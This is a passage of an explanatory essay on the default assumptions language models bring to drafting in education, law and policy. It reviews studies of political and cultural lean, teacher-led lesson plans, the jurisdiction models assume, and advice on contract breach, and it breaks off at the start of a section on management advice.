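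The experiment shows that pretraining text can cause a political lean that survives post-training. It probably exaggerates how much a given number of articles matters, because the new text came last and the model had been trained on little other Chinese text. Commercial models show the expected pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and in English, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%. In a comparison of 37 countries whose languages are spoken mostly within their own borders, the less free a country's press was, the more favourable models were to its government in the local language relative to English.

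Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence if it publishes a lot, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the training text and largely confined to one country. A small test on national vaccine schedules suggested that the mechanism isn't limited to state media. By the same reasoning, an education ministry with a large, consistently worded archive in a small language might find its own past assumptions in a model's draft.

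Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, appear to contradict this. They gave base and post-trained versions of seven models short accounts of clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which side had acted more justifiably. Six of the base models were close to neutral. Post-training shifted six of the seven models in the direction one might expect from the developer's home country. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it. Qwen 2.5 changed most, from roughly even odds to favouring China by about 18 to 1, and was the only model that ended up clearly pro-China. With seven models, a six-to-one split could be chance.

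Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model might have a preference that a multiple-choice question doesn't bring out. The metaphor experiments make that a serious possibility, since the river and the thief dominated only when the prompt sounded like an assistant. Bladon and Bent's data also contain a trace of the effect that Waight and colleagues describe. All seven base models moved towards China when the questions were in Chinese instead of English, though most moved only slightly. Pretraining text could therefore explain why a model's answers change with the language of the question, while post-training explains why different companies' models give different answers in the same language.

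### American models, Canadian opinions

American models do not always give the American answers we would expect if they simply reflected the quantity of text from each country. *The world's leading AI models may be more Canadian than American* (McIntyre, 2026), an article in the Canadian business publication The Logic, describes a test by the Toronto company Transformer Lab. The company took ten questions on which Canadians and Americans differ most from an international survey of public attitudes, the World Values Survey, and put them to versions of GPT, Claude, Grok, Llama and Qwen. Overall, the models' answers were closer to Canadian opinion, most clearly on confidence in government, immigration and national pride. They were closer to American opinion on the importance of religion and on whether most people can be trusted.

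Canada has about an eighth of the population of the United States, so Canadians can't have written most of the English-language web. Transformer Lab's co-founder Ali Asaria suggests that companies train assistants to be polite, tolerant and trusting of institutions, and "end up accidentally building a Canadian". Asaria also says the models may reflect wealthy, highly educated Westerners in general, whom companies may favour when they choose training data. The test wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

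*Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with people in those two countries, and all twenty were closer to the Americans. With only two countries in the comparison, though, each model had to be closer to one of them. Within Europe, *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) found that models matched opinion best in Scandinavia and central Europe and worst in some Balkan and Baltic countries, with Sweden at the top and Bulgaria at the bottom. These results fit an outlook common in rich, liberal countries better than they fit any one nationality. But that outlook doesn't explain the lean towards Japan that *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?* (Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados, 2026) found on open-ended questions about culture.

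Surveys are also limited as a guide to drafting because a model that refuses to state an opinion may still include values in its drafts. Claude refused to answer any of Transformer Lab's values questions unless told to answer as an American or a Canadian. It would presumably still write an appraisal policy on request, and the policy would contain assumptions about how far to trust teachers. A draft's facts and values could also come from different places. For example, a policy could be based on the powers of an American school district and a Canadian level of confidence in government.

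### What "training data default" can mean

Most defaults come from training data, if that term includes the example answers and ratings as well as the web text. The rest come from standing instructions or settings such as temperature. But this explains little about why a model assumes one thing instead of another.

Many people make the narrower claim that a model's default is the most common practice in the text it was trained on. To show this for teachers' targets, a researcher would have to count how often targets appear in policies in the pretraining text and check that a base model also supplies them when prompted in an assistant's voice. The strongest test would be to change the text and see whether the targets disappear. Waight and colleagues did the reverse with state media, adding it to the training text to see whether the model's answers changed. Without such evidence, the targets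 might equally come from raters who like measurable goals or from training on the outputs of another model that always includes them. An official who finds targets in a draft can conclude that this assistant tends to propose them, but not that most school systems use them.

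## What do language models assume about teaching?

Observers who score lessons under the ministries' appraisal policies need to know what a good lesson looks like, so the policies will contain a view of good teaching even if no official asked for one. Researchers have mostly looked for a view of good teaching in chatbots' lesson plans, which teachers often request, and have found plans in which the teacher explains a lot. But when one researcher had a model choose between descriptions of teaching, it tended to choose the ones in which students work things out for themselves.

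### Two ideas of a good lesson

Suppose a class of 13-year-olds is starting probability. In direct instruction, the teacher defines the term, works through an example with a die, then sets similar problems and corrects mistakes. The problems get harder until the students can solve them alone. The teacher and the textbook determine what counts as a right answer. In a learner-centred lesson, the students might start with a dice game and try to work out whether it is fair before being shown a method. They compare approaches and defend their reasoning, while the teacher asks questions and decides which solutions the class should discuss. Specialists call this discussion-based version dialogic instruction. Learner-centred teaching also includes letting students choose topics or set their own goals.

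Rubel and Goidel (2026), in *ChatGPT's Pedagogical Approach and the Potential for Hidden Curriculum*, describe the long dispute over direct instruction and dialogic teaching in mathematics. Both sides want students to practise and to understand the work. Supporters of direct instruction cite evidence that it works, particularly for struggling students. Critics reply that in segregated American schools it can mean drill for poor children while richer ones learn to argue. Dialogic teaching can also be unfair, because high-status students may dominate the discussion and problems set in everyday life may rely on references that working-class students don't share. It is also harder to evaluate because fewer classrooms use it.

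Better experiments could show how much mathematics students learn from each approach, but not how to weigh test scores against the habit of judging an argument for oneself, or how much authority a teacher should have. Those are value judgements, and school systems make them differently. Every lesson plan reflects such judgements, and a model's plan does so, in Rubel and Goidel's words, "without signaling that a contested choice has been made".

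### Who thinks and who talks

For *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025) first asked ten history teachers how they would request a lesson plan. Most wrote something short and general, so in August 2024 the researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot the request "Write a lesson plan for", followed by the name of each of the 53 standards in Massachusetts's eighth-grade civics curriculum. They then repeated the requests, asking for a "highly interactive" lesson. The two rounds produced 310 plans with 2,230 activities.

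Each activity in the lesson plans was coded with Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks thinking skills from lowest to highest as remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Remembering made up 45% of the activities, applying 24% and understanding 21%. Only 10% reached the top three levels, which educators call higher-order thinking. In Gemini's plans, 85% of the homework and extension activities were higher-order, compared with 9% of in-class activities. Asking for a "highly interactive" lesson reduced the share of remembering in Gemini's plans from 61% to 43%, but the share of creating stayed about the same.

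The 10% figure depends on a strict reading of the taxonomy. Trust and colleagues classified a mock protest and a debate about civil rights as "applying" because the teacher assigned the roles or the issue. Another coder might have classified the debate as "evaluating." A five-minute warm-up also counts as much toward the figure as a 30-minute debate.

Trust and colleagues also found no content about marginalised groups in 94% of the activities. That figure overstates the problem because it includes warm-ups and lessons on topics such as the structure of state government. The omissions are more telling where the curriculum asked for such content. ChatGPT's plan on equal protection for race, gender and disability mentioned no women's or disability rights activists and left out the Americans with Disabilities Act. Gemini produced no plans for seven standards, including ones on elections and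 political protest. Google was restricting Gemini's answers about elections at the time, so at least some of these gaps probably came from a company rule rather than the training text.

In *Pedagogical Biases in AI-Powered Educational Tools*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues examined 90 AI-generated lesson plans to see who controls the lesson and who talks in it. The plans covered six topics in mathematics, science and history. A third came from plain GPT-4 and the rest from MagicSchool and SchoolAI, two products for teachers with over a million users each. They scored the plans for student agency, which includes setting goals, making choices and sharing authority with the teacher. They also sorted the talk in each plan into five types: rote repetition, questions that test recall, exposition, discussion, and dialogue that builds a common understanding.

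The plans from all three sources were mostly teacher-centred. They often had students interact, share ideas and solve problems, but rarely had them set goals, take the initiative or share authority. Rote was the most common type of talk, and there was little dialogue. The article gives no numerical scores, so it is hard to judge how far the plans fell short. It also describes a typical "rote" plan as having a real-world scenario, definitions, worked examples and a summary, which sounds more like exposition than rote.

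Chen and colleagues also built their own generator on GPT-4 and put a definition of student agency into its instructions. Its plans scored significantly higher in all three subjects. They had students assess themselves and each other, and let them choose research topics and ways to present their work. Some improvement was almost guaranteed, because the researchers scored the plans against the same framework they had given the model. Still, the experiment shows that GPT-4 could write a learner-centred plan when told what one was, so the teacher-led plan is only a default. In the civics study, though, the words "highly interactive" did little to change that default.

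### What a description of the school changes

Rubel and Goidel tested whether the default also depends on which students the plan is for. In December 2024, they asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4 Turbo, for a five-lesson unit on probability for eighth-graders working at grade level. One version of the request added that the students attended "a successful school" with high exam scores, whose graduates all went to four-year colleges. Another described "a struggling school" with low scores, where most graduates did not go to four-year colleges. Three runs of each version produced 45 lessons. The researchers then sorted the 368 verbs that described what the teacher should do into five groups.

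| What the teacher does | No label | "Successful" | "Struggling" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows or explains | 58% | 47% | 43% |
| Discusses or draws out ideas | 34% | 29% | 28% |
| Monitors, supports or assesses | 5% | 18% | 18% |
| Manages the class | 3% | 6% | 4% |
| Attends to feelings and motivation | 0% | 1% | 8% |

Explaining was about 1.6 or 1.7 times as common as drawing out ideas under every version. In *What Kind of Mathematics Teacher is ChatGPT?*, Cameron and Mesiti (2024) had earlier found a similar sequence of introduction, demonstration and practice.

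The labels had more effect on the content. Two of the three units for the "successful" school included advanced topics that appeared nowhere else, such as formal set notation and large computer simulations. Only that school's students presented their findings. The "struggling" school got more review games, more short reflections at the end of lessons, and a final test in every unit. Its teachers were also the only ones told to celebrate progress and build a supportive atmosphere.

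A supporter of direct instruction might defend the extra checking, since students with low scores may benefit from it. Leaving out the advanced mathematics is harder to defend, because every version of the request said the students were at grade level. Rubel and Goidel compare the pattern to the "hidden curriculum" that the sociologist Jean Anyon described in 1980, in which American schools in working-class communities stressed following directions while those in affluent ones encouraged independent thinking.

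The experiment is small. A statistical test found that the mix of verbs differed between the versions (p < 0.001), but it treated the 368 verbs as independent when they came from only nine units, so it overstates the certainty. Counting teachers' verbs is also a poor measure of how students spend their time, since a long investigation may need only one instruction to the teacher. Rubel and Goidel acknowledge that the model may have responded to the more negative tone of "struggling" compared with "successful", and not to any association with particular students.

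Feedback on students' writing can similarly change with the student. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) found that when the text signalled a male student, models more often made suggestions that left decisions to the writer. Context can therefore replace one unstated assumption with another. If an official pasted a report on failing schools into a request for an appraisal policy, the draft might include more unrequested monitoring, though these studies did not test policies.

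### What people write without a model

None of the lesson-plan studies so far had teachers write plans for the same topics, and teachers' own materials may have the same faults. Trust and colleagues cite research on plans from Teachers Pay Teachers, a site where teachers sell materials to each other. The research found that these plans were of low to moderate quality and often ignored marginalised groups. If a chatbot's plan replaces one of them, the lesson may be no worse.

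*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) offers the best comparison so far. It compares human and model work on two smaller parts of a teacher's job, writing mathematics problems and commenting on essays. The human work consisted of 1,477 exercises from Illustrative Mathematics, a published American curriculum, and 3,021 comments by 61 experienced American teachers on 448 student essays. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, wrote problems for the same units and comments on the same essays.

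Computation problems made up 49% of the curriculum's exercises and 81% of the models'. Fewer than 1% of the models' problems had students analyse someone's reasoning, and fewer than 1% had them connect different representations, such as an equation and a graph. On essays, 48% of the teachers' comments and 73% of the models' called for a mechanical fix, such as correcting a spelling. Comments phrased as commands made up 47% of the teachers' comments and 73% of the models'. Questions to the writer were uncommon in the teachers' comments and even rarer in the models'.

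Computation and correction were already the most common forms in the human material. The models made these forms even more common and the rare ones rarer, much as post-training did to metaphors and stories. Some of the six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, are much newer than the 2024 chatbots in the civics and probability studies, but their problems and comments were still more alike than the human ones.

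The mathematics comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Curriculum designers plan a set of exercises together and try to avoid repetition, whereas each request to a model was for a single problem. Tan and colleagues partly corrected for this by also asking for 20 possible problems, or 20 deliberately varied ones, at once. The share of computation then fell to 64%, still well above 49%. The gap might be smaller for ordinary teachers' worksheets, which might contain more computation than a carefully designed curriculum. The essay comments are stronger evidence about teachers because practising teachers wrote them.

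Studies that compare whole lesson plans by AI and by people mostly measure quality. *GenAITEd Ghana* (2026) cites a study in which music teachers struggled to tell AI plans from human ones but still rated the human ones higher. *Co-Designing Interdisciplinary Design Projects with AI* (2025) describes a comparison in which working teachers found AI plans efficient and well structured but had doubts about their creativity and fit with local needs.

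*An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) reports an experiment comparing what students learned from lessons planned by ChatGPT and by teachers. Average scores rose from 38.4 to 61.2 in the group taught from ChatGPT's plans and from 34.0 to 55.3 in the group taught from teachers' plans. The final scores did not differ significantly, and the paper concludes that the AI plans were at least as effective. But the experiment had only 39 students in total, so it could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

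The critics also judge the plans by their own views of good teaching, so someone could accept every count in these studies and still think the plans are good. Chen and colleagues call teacher-centred methods "outdated", but some people still think direct instruction serves weaker students best. The scale that Trust and colleagues used for multicultural content gives its top rating to lessons in which students take action on social problems, an aim that some parents and governments would reject. Even Bloom's taxonomy is open to the objection that students need to remember what the branches of government are before they can evaluate the balance between them.

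### Lessons outside the United States

The evidence is also mostly American. Trust and colleagues used one state's standards, Chen and colleagues used American national and New York standards, and Tan and colleagues used an American curriculum and American teachers. Rubel and Goidel work in Israel, but the school labels they tested come from American debates.

In *Generative AI and digital neocolonialism in global education*, Nyaaba, Wright and Choi (2026) tested GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 for Western assumptions in answers about the Global North and South. They ran the tests between March and May 2024, so the models were about two years out of date when the paper appeared. In their best-known example, Gemini gave the same four seasons for the United States and Ghana, although West Africa has two main seasons. However, the prompt printed in the paper, "what seasons are there in a year?",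 names no country. The result may therefore show Gemini's default answer rather than the one it would give a Ghanaian teacher who mentioned Ghana.

Nyaaba and colleagues also describe a chatbot's plan for an introductory lesson on environmental science that relied on students having their own computers or tablets, which many public schools in developing countries cannot provide. That assumption can make a plan useless, whatever theory of teaching it follows. But the paper gives single examples and does not count how often such cases occur. The national-facts test by Mor-Lan and colleagues is much stronger evidence of a lean towards the United States, though it did not involve lesson plans.

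### Stated beliefs and policy language

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, tested a model's preferences directly. A panel of 23 experts rated 48 principles for AI in education over several rounds. Autenrieth turned each principle into three short scenarios, one that followed it, one that was neutral and one that went against it. In December 2025, GPT-5.1 chose between every possible pair of the 144 scenarios ten times, making 102,960 choices in all. Autenrieth then gave each scenario x an average score μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit this formula for the probability that the model picks x over y:

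P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If two scenarios' scores are 2 points apart and each has a variance of 1, the model should pick the higher-scoring one about 92% of the time. The fitted scores correctly predicted which scenario the model favoured in 93% of pairs, so its choices were far from random.

The scores ranged from −9.65 to +6.62. A scenario in which an AI tutor shows examples and asks the learner to find the pattern scored +5.07, the fifth highest. One that classified students by performance scored −6.33. These choices show the opposite tendency from the lesson plans.

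These results are weaker evidence of a theory of teaching than the volume of data suggests. Few people would choose some of the low-scoring scenarios, such as one that presented Western culture as superior. The scenarios also concern what an AI tutor should do with a learner, not how a teacher should run a class of 30. Autenrieth reports that the model largely agreed with the experts where they agreed with each other, but the panel took one side in the teaching dispute. None of its members put an achievement-oriented approach first, and 82% put it last. The study covered one model and was entirely in German.

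Teachers show a similar gap between belief and practice. In an older round of TALIS, the OECD's international survey of teachers, 94% saw themselves as facilitators of students' own enquiry. Yet they reported using passive methods, such as presenting a summary of recent work, more often than active ones. Fewer than a third set projects lasting a week or more. The national association of American mathematics teachers promoted dialogic teaching in its 1989 and 2000 standards, but direct instruction remained more common in classrooms.

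The training text probably contains the same split. Statements of principle favour enquiry, while lesson plans are full of explanations and exercises. A model that continues each kind of document in its usual style would produce learner-centred principles and teacher-led plans without any contradiction in its training. This explanation would fit what base models do, but these studies don't test it. People who rate models' answers may also like statements that sound open-minded.

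If the explanation is right, the lesson-plan studies could be a poor guide to what a model will put in a policy. International agencies have promoted learner-centred teaching to governments for decades, so a model asked for a national policy may use their vocabulary. None of these studies had a model write or recommend an education policy.

Naming the country in the request may not help much. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2026), in *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries*, compared models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI with 278,383 teachers who answered questions about AI in the 2024 round of TALIS. The models answered the same questions, first as a teacher and then as a teacher from a particular country. They overestimated both the benefits and the risks that teachers saw, and made countries look more alike than they were. Adding the country brought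 only limited improvement, although some models partly reproduced the ranking of countries. The questions were about AI, not how to teach, but the results show that a model told to answer as a Swedish teacher may not give Swedish teachers' views.

Researchers could test the difference between documents by asking one model for a lesson plan, a teaching policy and an observation rubric, then coding all three for who explains, who asks questions and who decides what is correct. In the two ministries' schools, a teacher could get a low score for following an assistant's lesson plan if a rubric from the same assistant rewards letting students find their own methods.

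## Which country's law and whose legal theory do language models assume?

A teacher who gets a low score may want to challenge it, so an appraisal policy also needs an appeals procedure. Drafting one requires assumptions about employment law, such as whether the teacher can go on to a tribunal. If the request names no country, the model may use one country's rules without stating this in the draft. The appeal panel also needs a standard for its decisions. It could uphold every score that followed the procedure, or it could consider whether the score was fair to a teacher who had been ill all year. Lawyers in the same country disagree about questions like this, so a draft can contain a default legal theory as well as a default jurisdiction (the place whose rules apply).

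### The country a model assumes

For *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short requests about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". None named a country, and each had an English and a Chinese version. They sent the requests to four American models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and three Chinese ones. Each model answered every request three times, once with no added instruction, once when told to be helpful and concise, and once when told to give only one answer. A bilingual annotator read all 2,520 answers and recorded whose rules each one used, without knowing which model had written it.

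The table pools results from the seven models and leaves out the "helpful" condition, in which 25% of the English answers used US rules and 45% of the Chinese answers used Chinese rules.

| Request | US rules | Chinese rules | Another country's rules | Several countries' rules | No particular country's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no instruction | 24% | 4% | 1% | 46% | 25% |
| English, one answer only | 74.5% | 1% | 16% | 0% | 8% |
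| Chinese, no instruction | 1% | 51% | 0% | 12% | 35% |
| Chinese, one answer only | 2% | 53.3% | 1% | 0% | 43% |

The models usually answered English requests by comparing countries or staying general. When they had to give one answer, they mostly used US rules. In Chinese, about half the answers used Chinese rules either way. A request for a policy is somewhat like a request for one answer, because a policy can't offer three countries' appeals procedures as alternatives.

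All seven models leaned towards the US when asked in English and towards China when asked in Chinese, under all three conditions. Hardly any of the answers in Chinese used US rules, so the models don't have one worldwide default, such as American law. The developer's nationality doesn't explain the pattern either. When they had to give one answer in English, the Chinese models used US rules 81% of the time and the American models 70%.

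On this evidence, we should expect legal assumptions to converge among institutions that write in the same language rather than worldwide. Ministries in Ghana and Ireland could both get English drafts based on American law, while a ministry in Beijing gets one based on Chinese law. Choosing the law by language would mislead a Chinese speaker in California who asks in Chinese about overtime pay. It can also mislead people who share a language with a larger neighbour. Wang and Suresh cite a report of Canadian accountants correcting AI-generated tax guidance that applied US rules to Canadian taxpayers.

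Chinese answers may contain some American material. The annotator recorded only the main framework, and Mor-Lan and colleagues found that models often add an American fact to a correct local one.

Wang and Suresh acknowledge several limits. One person did almost all the coding, although a second coder agreed on 83% of a sample of 150 answers. The requests were bare phrases, whereas real users add details as they go. The audit also doesn't establish whether the pattern comes from the training text, slight differences in translation, or hidden instructions that companies add to their products. It covers only two languages, and Chinese may be a special case because one country produces most of the legal text in it. Spanish and Arabic are each official in about 20 countries, so models may have no obvious default country for them.

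### Accuracy when the user names the place

A user can avoid a wrong assumption by naming the place, and Wang and Suresh suggest that models should ask for it. But a model may know the law of some places better than others. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 everyday legal problems from Reddit, removed clues to their location, and set each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Three models from late 2024 had to answer each question, cite a law and summarise it. Two lawyers then looked up the cited laws.

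The models made an error in 45% of answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Some of these errors were small, such as citing the wrong subsection, but the rates of major errors followed the same order, at 24%, 37% and 46%. For Sydney, the models did better on national law than on state law. They got 39% of their 33 citations of Australia's Fair Work Act wrong, and none of their 32 citations of the New South Wales tenancy act was entirely right. Curran and colleagues suspect that the web contains more text about the laws of larger places, but they did not test this. Newer assistants that look up statutes before answering may do much better.

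These errors make drafts worse, but not necessarily more alike. Curran and colleagues asked each question ten times and found that models' answers varied more when they were more likely to contain errors (word-for-word repetition and error had a correlation of −0.89). Davey and colleagues' comparison of languages suggested the same. A small jurisdiction might therefore get drafts that are less reliable but more varied, at least until models become more accurate about its law.

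### Keep the promise or pay for breaking it

Suppose a school hires a carpenter to build shelves for $5,000, and anyone else would charge $7,000 at short notice. Another customer then offers the carpenter $8,000 for the same week. The carpenter could break the contract, pay the school the extra $2,000 it needs to hire someone else, and still be $1,000 better off. Lawyers call the $2,000 "expectation damages", because it puts the school in the position it expected to be in. They call the carpenter's choice an "efficient breach", because one party gains and nobody loses.

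Legal theorists disagree about whether the carpenter does anything wrong. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that a duty to keep a contract means only "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it". Richard Posner, a later judge, called a contract "an option to perform or pay". But on the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's view, the carpenter should build the shelves, because a deliberate breach overrides a choice that belonged to the other party, and money alone can't put that right.

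Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, put cases of this kind to five AI systems and collected 158,388 decisions. The share that recommended breach ranged from 3.9% to 100%. In Rizner's account, also titled *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, GPT-5 always recommended breach, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 71.3% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 had the lowest rate. All the models correctly calculated the price at which breach would become profitable, so arithmetic errors don't explain the differences. Rizner suggests that developers may have given the models different moral limits.

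Small changes to the case affected the models' advice. Adding a liquidated-damages clause, which fixes in advance what a party must pay for breaking the contract, raised the rate of breach advice by 8.9 percentage points on average. People in earlier experiments similarly treated such a clause as permission to breach. Telling the model to act as the client's attorney raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate by 24.4 points, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21.0 and left GPT-5's at 100%. This instruction narrowed the gap between the models, but their advice as attorneys still differed.

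The study is a working paper from Filevine, a legal software company where Rizner is a product manager. The company may benefit if customers believe that choosing a model takes expertise. The large number of decisions also provides less evidence than it seems to, because they come from only five systems answering variations on one question. But a gap of 96 percentage points is too large for sampling error to explain, and it is the clearest evidence so far that models from different companies can have opposite defaults on a question of value.

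### Following the rule

Models agree much more when a legal rule gives an answer. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) had GPT-4o decide an appeal in a simulated war crimes case. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Law students had behaved the same way in an earlier run of the experiment, while professional judges had done the opposite.

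Lawyers call this approach formalism, meaning that the decision-maker applies the rule and disregards everything else about the people involved. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found it in models from three companies. They compared about 50,000 decisions by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the rule against what seemed just in the case. Models told to follow the law largely ignored justice, and vice versa. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties made them somewhat less rigid, but they stayed far more rigid than people, and their decisions varied much less than people's.

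Eric Posner, a law professor and co-author of the war crimes experiment, argued in an April 2026 lecture that models learn the "official story" of law, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* His explanation fits what is known about training text. Published opinions present each decision as following from the rules, even if sympathy decided the outcome, so a model trained on them would learn the justification without the motive. Posner doesn't regard the result as simply an improvement on human judges, and he asked the audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

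Newer models show a different kind of agreement. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, the facts of 110 cases that had split the US Supreme Court. With no further guidance, the models gave the majority's answer 91% of the time on average. The Court had published all the decisions by June 2025, so the models may have already known the outcomes, which could explain much of this agreement.

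Zheng and colleagues then described a justice's legal philosophy without naming the justice, using 14 questions such as whether law depends on moral principles. The models had to predict that justice's answer in a case. When the justice had dissented, the models were right 41% of the time, up from 9% without the description, but they still gave the majority's view in most of these cases.

A model can keep its default position even when told to argue for the other side. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write over 140,000 legal memos based on 20 real police reports about shoplifting and drug offences. They were looking for racial bias, but found that the model tended to recommend prosecution whatever the suspect's race, even when they asked for the defence lawyer's view or added a clear legal flaw, such as unconstitutional conduct by the police.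 GPT-3.5 Turbo is now several generations old, so the finding is weak evidence of what a current model would recommend.

### What counts as reasonable

Law often sets a standard instead of a precise rule. For example, a shop must clean up a spill within a reasonable time, and a judge or jury decides what that means. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco asked 26 models from six companies for the reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the hours of notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Each model answered each question 20 times. They also surveyed 500 people. About half answered the same questions, and the rest gave the ideal amount instead.

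The models' typical answers were usually close to people's, but the amount of variation differed significantly on 20 of the 25 questions, and the models varied less on most of those. Almost every model gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice, and at least half of the models' answers priced a permit for a demonstration in a park at exactly $50. Patel and colleagues report the median distance from the middle answer for 22 questions. By that measure, models varied less than people on 13 questions, the same amount on four and more on five, including how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation.

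The models' answers also tended to favour governments and companies. Their median answer for the immigrant's detention was 90 days, compared with 10 for people. Their answers let an employer bar a former employee from working for competitors for 12 months, compared with six for people, and set a car maker's spending on extra safety features at 5% of its profits, compared with 15%.

Patel and colleagues conclude that models sometimes treat a flexible standard as a fixed rule, and they think the training text is unlikely to have contained the answers. For some questions, however, it probably did. California's civil code presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice from a landlord, and US immigration law sets a 90-day period for removing someone after a final order. The models may have been recalling American rules while the people were giving their own opinions. If so, some of what looks like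 a pro-government legal theory is really a default to American law, and the same questions in Chinese might produce different numbers.

### One model or several

A rough calculation from the breach study suggests that sharing a supplier makes companies more likely to get the same legal advice. Suppose two companies each ask a model whether to break a similar contract, and treat each answer as an independent draw at the rates Rizner reports. If both use GPT-5, they always get the same advice. If both use Claude Opus 4.1, they get the same advice about 92% of the time. If each picks at random among GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, they get the same advice 51% of the time, about as often as if each had tossed a coin to decide.

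So a market of several models need not make users alike the way one shared model does. We don't know how alike lawyers would be without models, because Rizner and Krzus had no lawyers answer the same cases. The variety also depends on companies using different models, and Pulvino and colleagues point out that many legal products with different names are built on the same few. Two law firms could therefore buy from different vendors and still get the same default. Changing supplier also won't change the answer on questions where the models agree, such as the landlord's 24 hours.

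Some variety is not worth having. An American appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, asked AI models whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy included installing an in-ground trampoline. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes of this kind, wording each question in nine ways. The answers varied between models, and slight changes of wording could reverse them. This variety comes from accidents of phrasing rather than different views of the law, and a party to a lawsuit could exploit it by trying wordings until one gave a helpful answer.

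### Contracts and legislation

Advising on a contract is different from drafting one. In a 2025 Thomson Reuters survey that Pulvino and colleagues cite, 58% of legal respondents whose organisations used generative AI named contract drafting as a use. There is much less evidence about what the models put into the contracts. *Artificial Incompetence?* (2026), in the *Southern California Law Review*, found that ChatGPT appeared to favour companies and nonprofit organisations over individuals when acting as a negotiation assistant. Its work, like the lesson plans for "successful" and "struggling" schools, seems to have depended on who the client was.

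A method from contract law could measure drafting defaults more directly. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) took real contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to predict it from the rest, to test whether a court could fill a gap from the text alone. The same design could show whether several models fill the gap with the same term, and how often the parties had chosen something else. Lawyers have long copied clauses from earlier contracts, so a study would have to compare models with that practice, not with contracts written from scratch.

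Drafting and advice could also reinforce each other. The breach study suggests that if a drafting model routinely added liquidated-damages clauses, models would advise more companies to break their contracts. Rizner proposes that parties who expect to rely on AI name a "model of record" in advance. That would make the advice more predictable, but the parties would also be choosing a theory of contract, perhaps without realising it.

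None of these studies tested models on drafting legislation. A legislature's lawyers would normally tell the model which jurisdiction they are drafting for, so the country it assumes by default should matter less than it does for a member of the public. The lawyers would still have to choose between a fixed number and a reasonableness standard, and a model that tends to turn standards into numbers could shift that choice in many bills at once.

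### Should judges write alike?

More uniform legal writing can be good, and some Canadian lawyers wanted it before judges had chatbots. *Banish Your Backlog* (Crocco, 2023) cites research by the lawyer Jon Khan on British Columbia's Supreme Court. Between 1980 and 2018, the median decision grew by almost 1,000 words, to 4,740, and the median time to deliver it rose from eight days to 28. In *Deliberate "Design"* (2026), Khan argues that nobody designed Canada's legal system around the people who use it, and recommends standardization as one of several reforms. A common layout could help someone without a lawyer find out why they lost, and help researchers compare cases. Khan also warns reformers not to be confident that any particular change will work.

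*Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a column on the Canadian legal website Slaw, calls Khan's case for standardizing compelling but objects to letting software do it. Canadian judges may not delegate their decisions to AI, though some use it to summarize the facts or the law. The column argues that judges who do this gradually become editors of a machine's text. Canada's common law, which judges build up case by case, develops because different judges reach their conclusions by different routes. If their writing converges, it should be because they have considered what serves the parties and the public, not because they have picked up the habits of a model, which nobody chose with courts in mind.

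The column's evidence is indirect, because it relies on studies of essays and on the prosecution memos from GPT-3.5 Turbo, not on judgments that judges wrote with AI. But its distinction between chosen and accidental uniformity is useful, and is compatible with much of what Khan wants. A court can require the same headings in every decision and leave each judge to fill them in. Readers might then notice disagreements between judges more easily, because they would know where to look. If a model summarises the law under those headings, however, it also supplies some of the reasoning.

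The same applies to the panel that hears teachers' appeals. A standard form could require it to record whether the school followed the procedure and whether the score was fair in the circumstances. If panel members fill in the form themselves, they may still disagree about the teacher who was ill all year. If a model drafts the answers from the appraisal rules, the experiments on formalism suggest it will usually uphold the score.

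## What management advice do language models favour?

A ministry has to decide whether to score teachers, who will do it, and what the scores are for. Experienced managers disagree about management decisions like these. The ministry could run appraisal from the capital or leave it to head teachers, and it could aim for better exam results next year or better teachers in ten years. Researchers have given language models choices of this kind, usually about companies, and the models have often picked the same side.

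### Seven strategic choices

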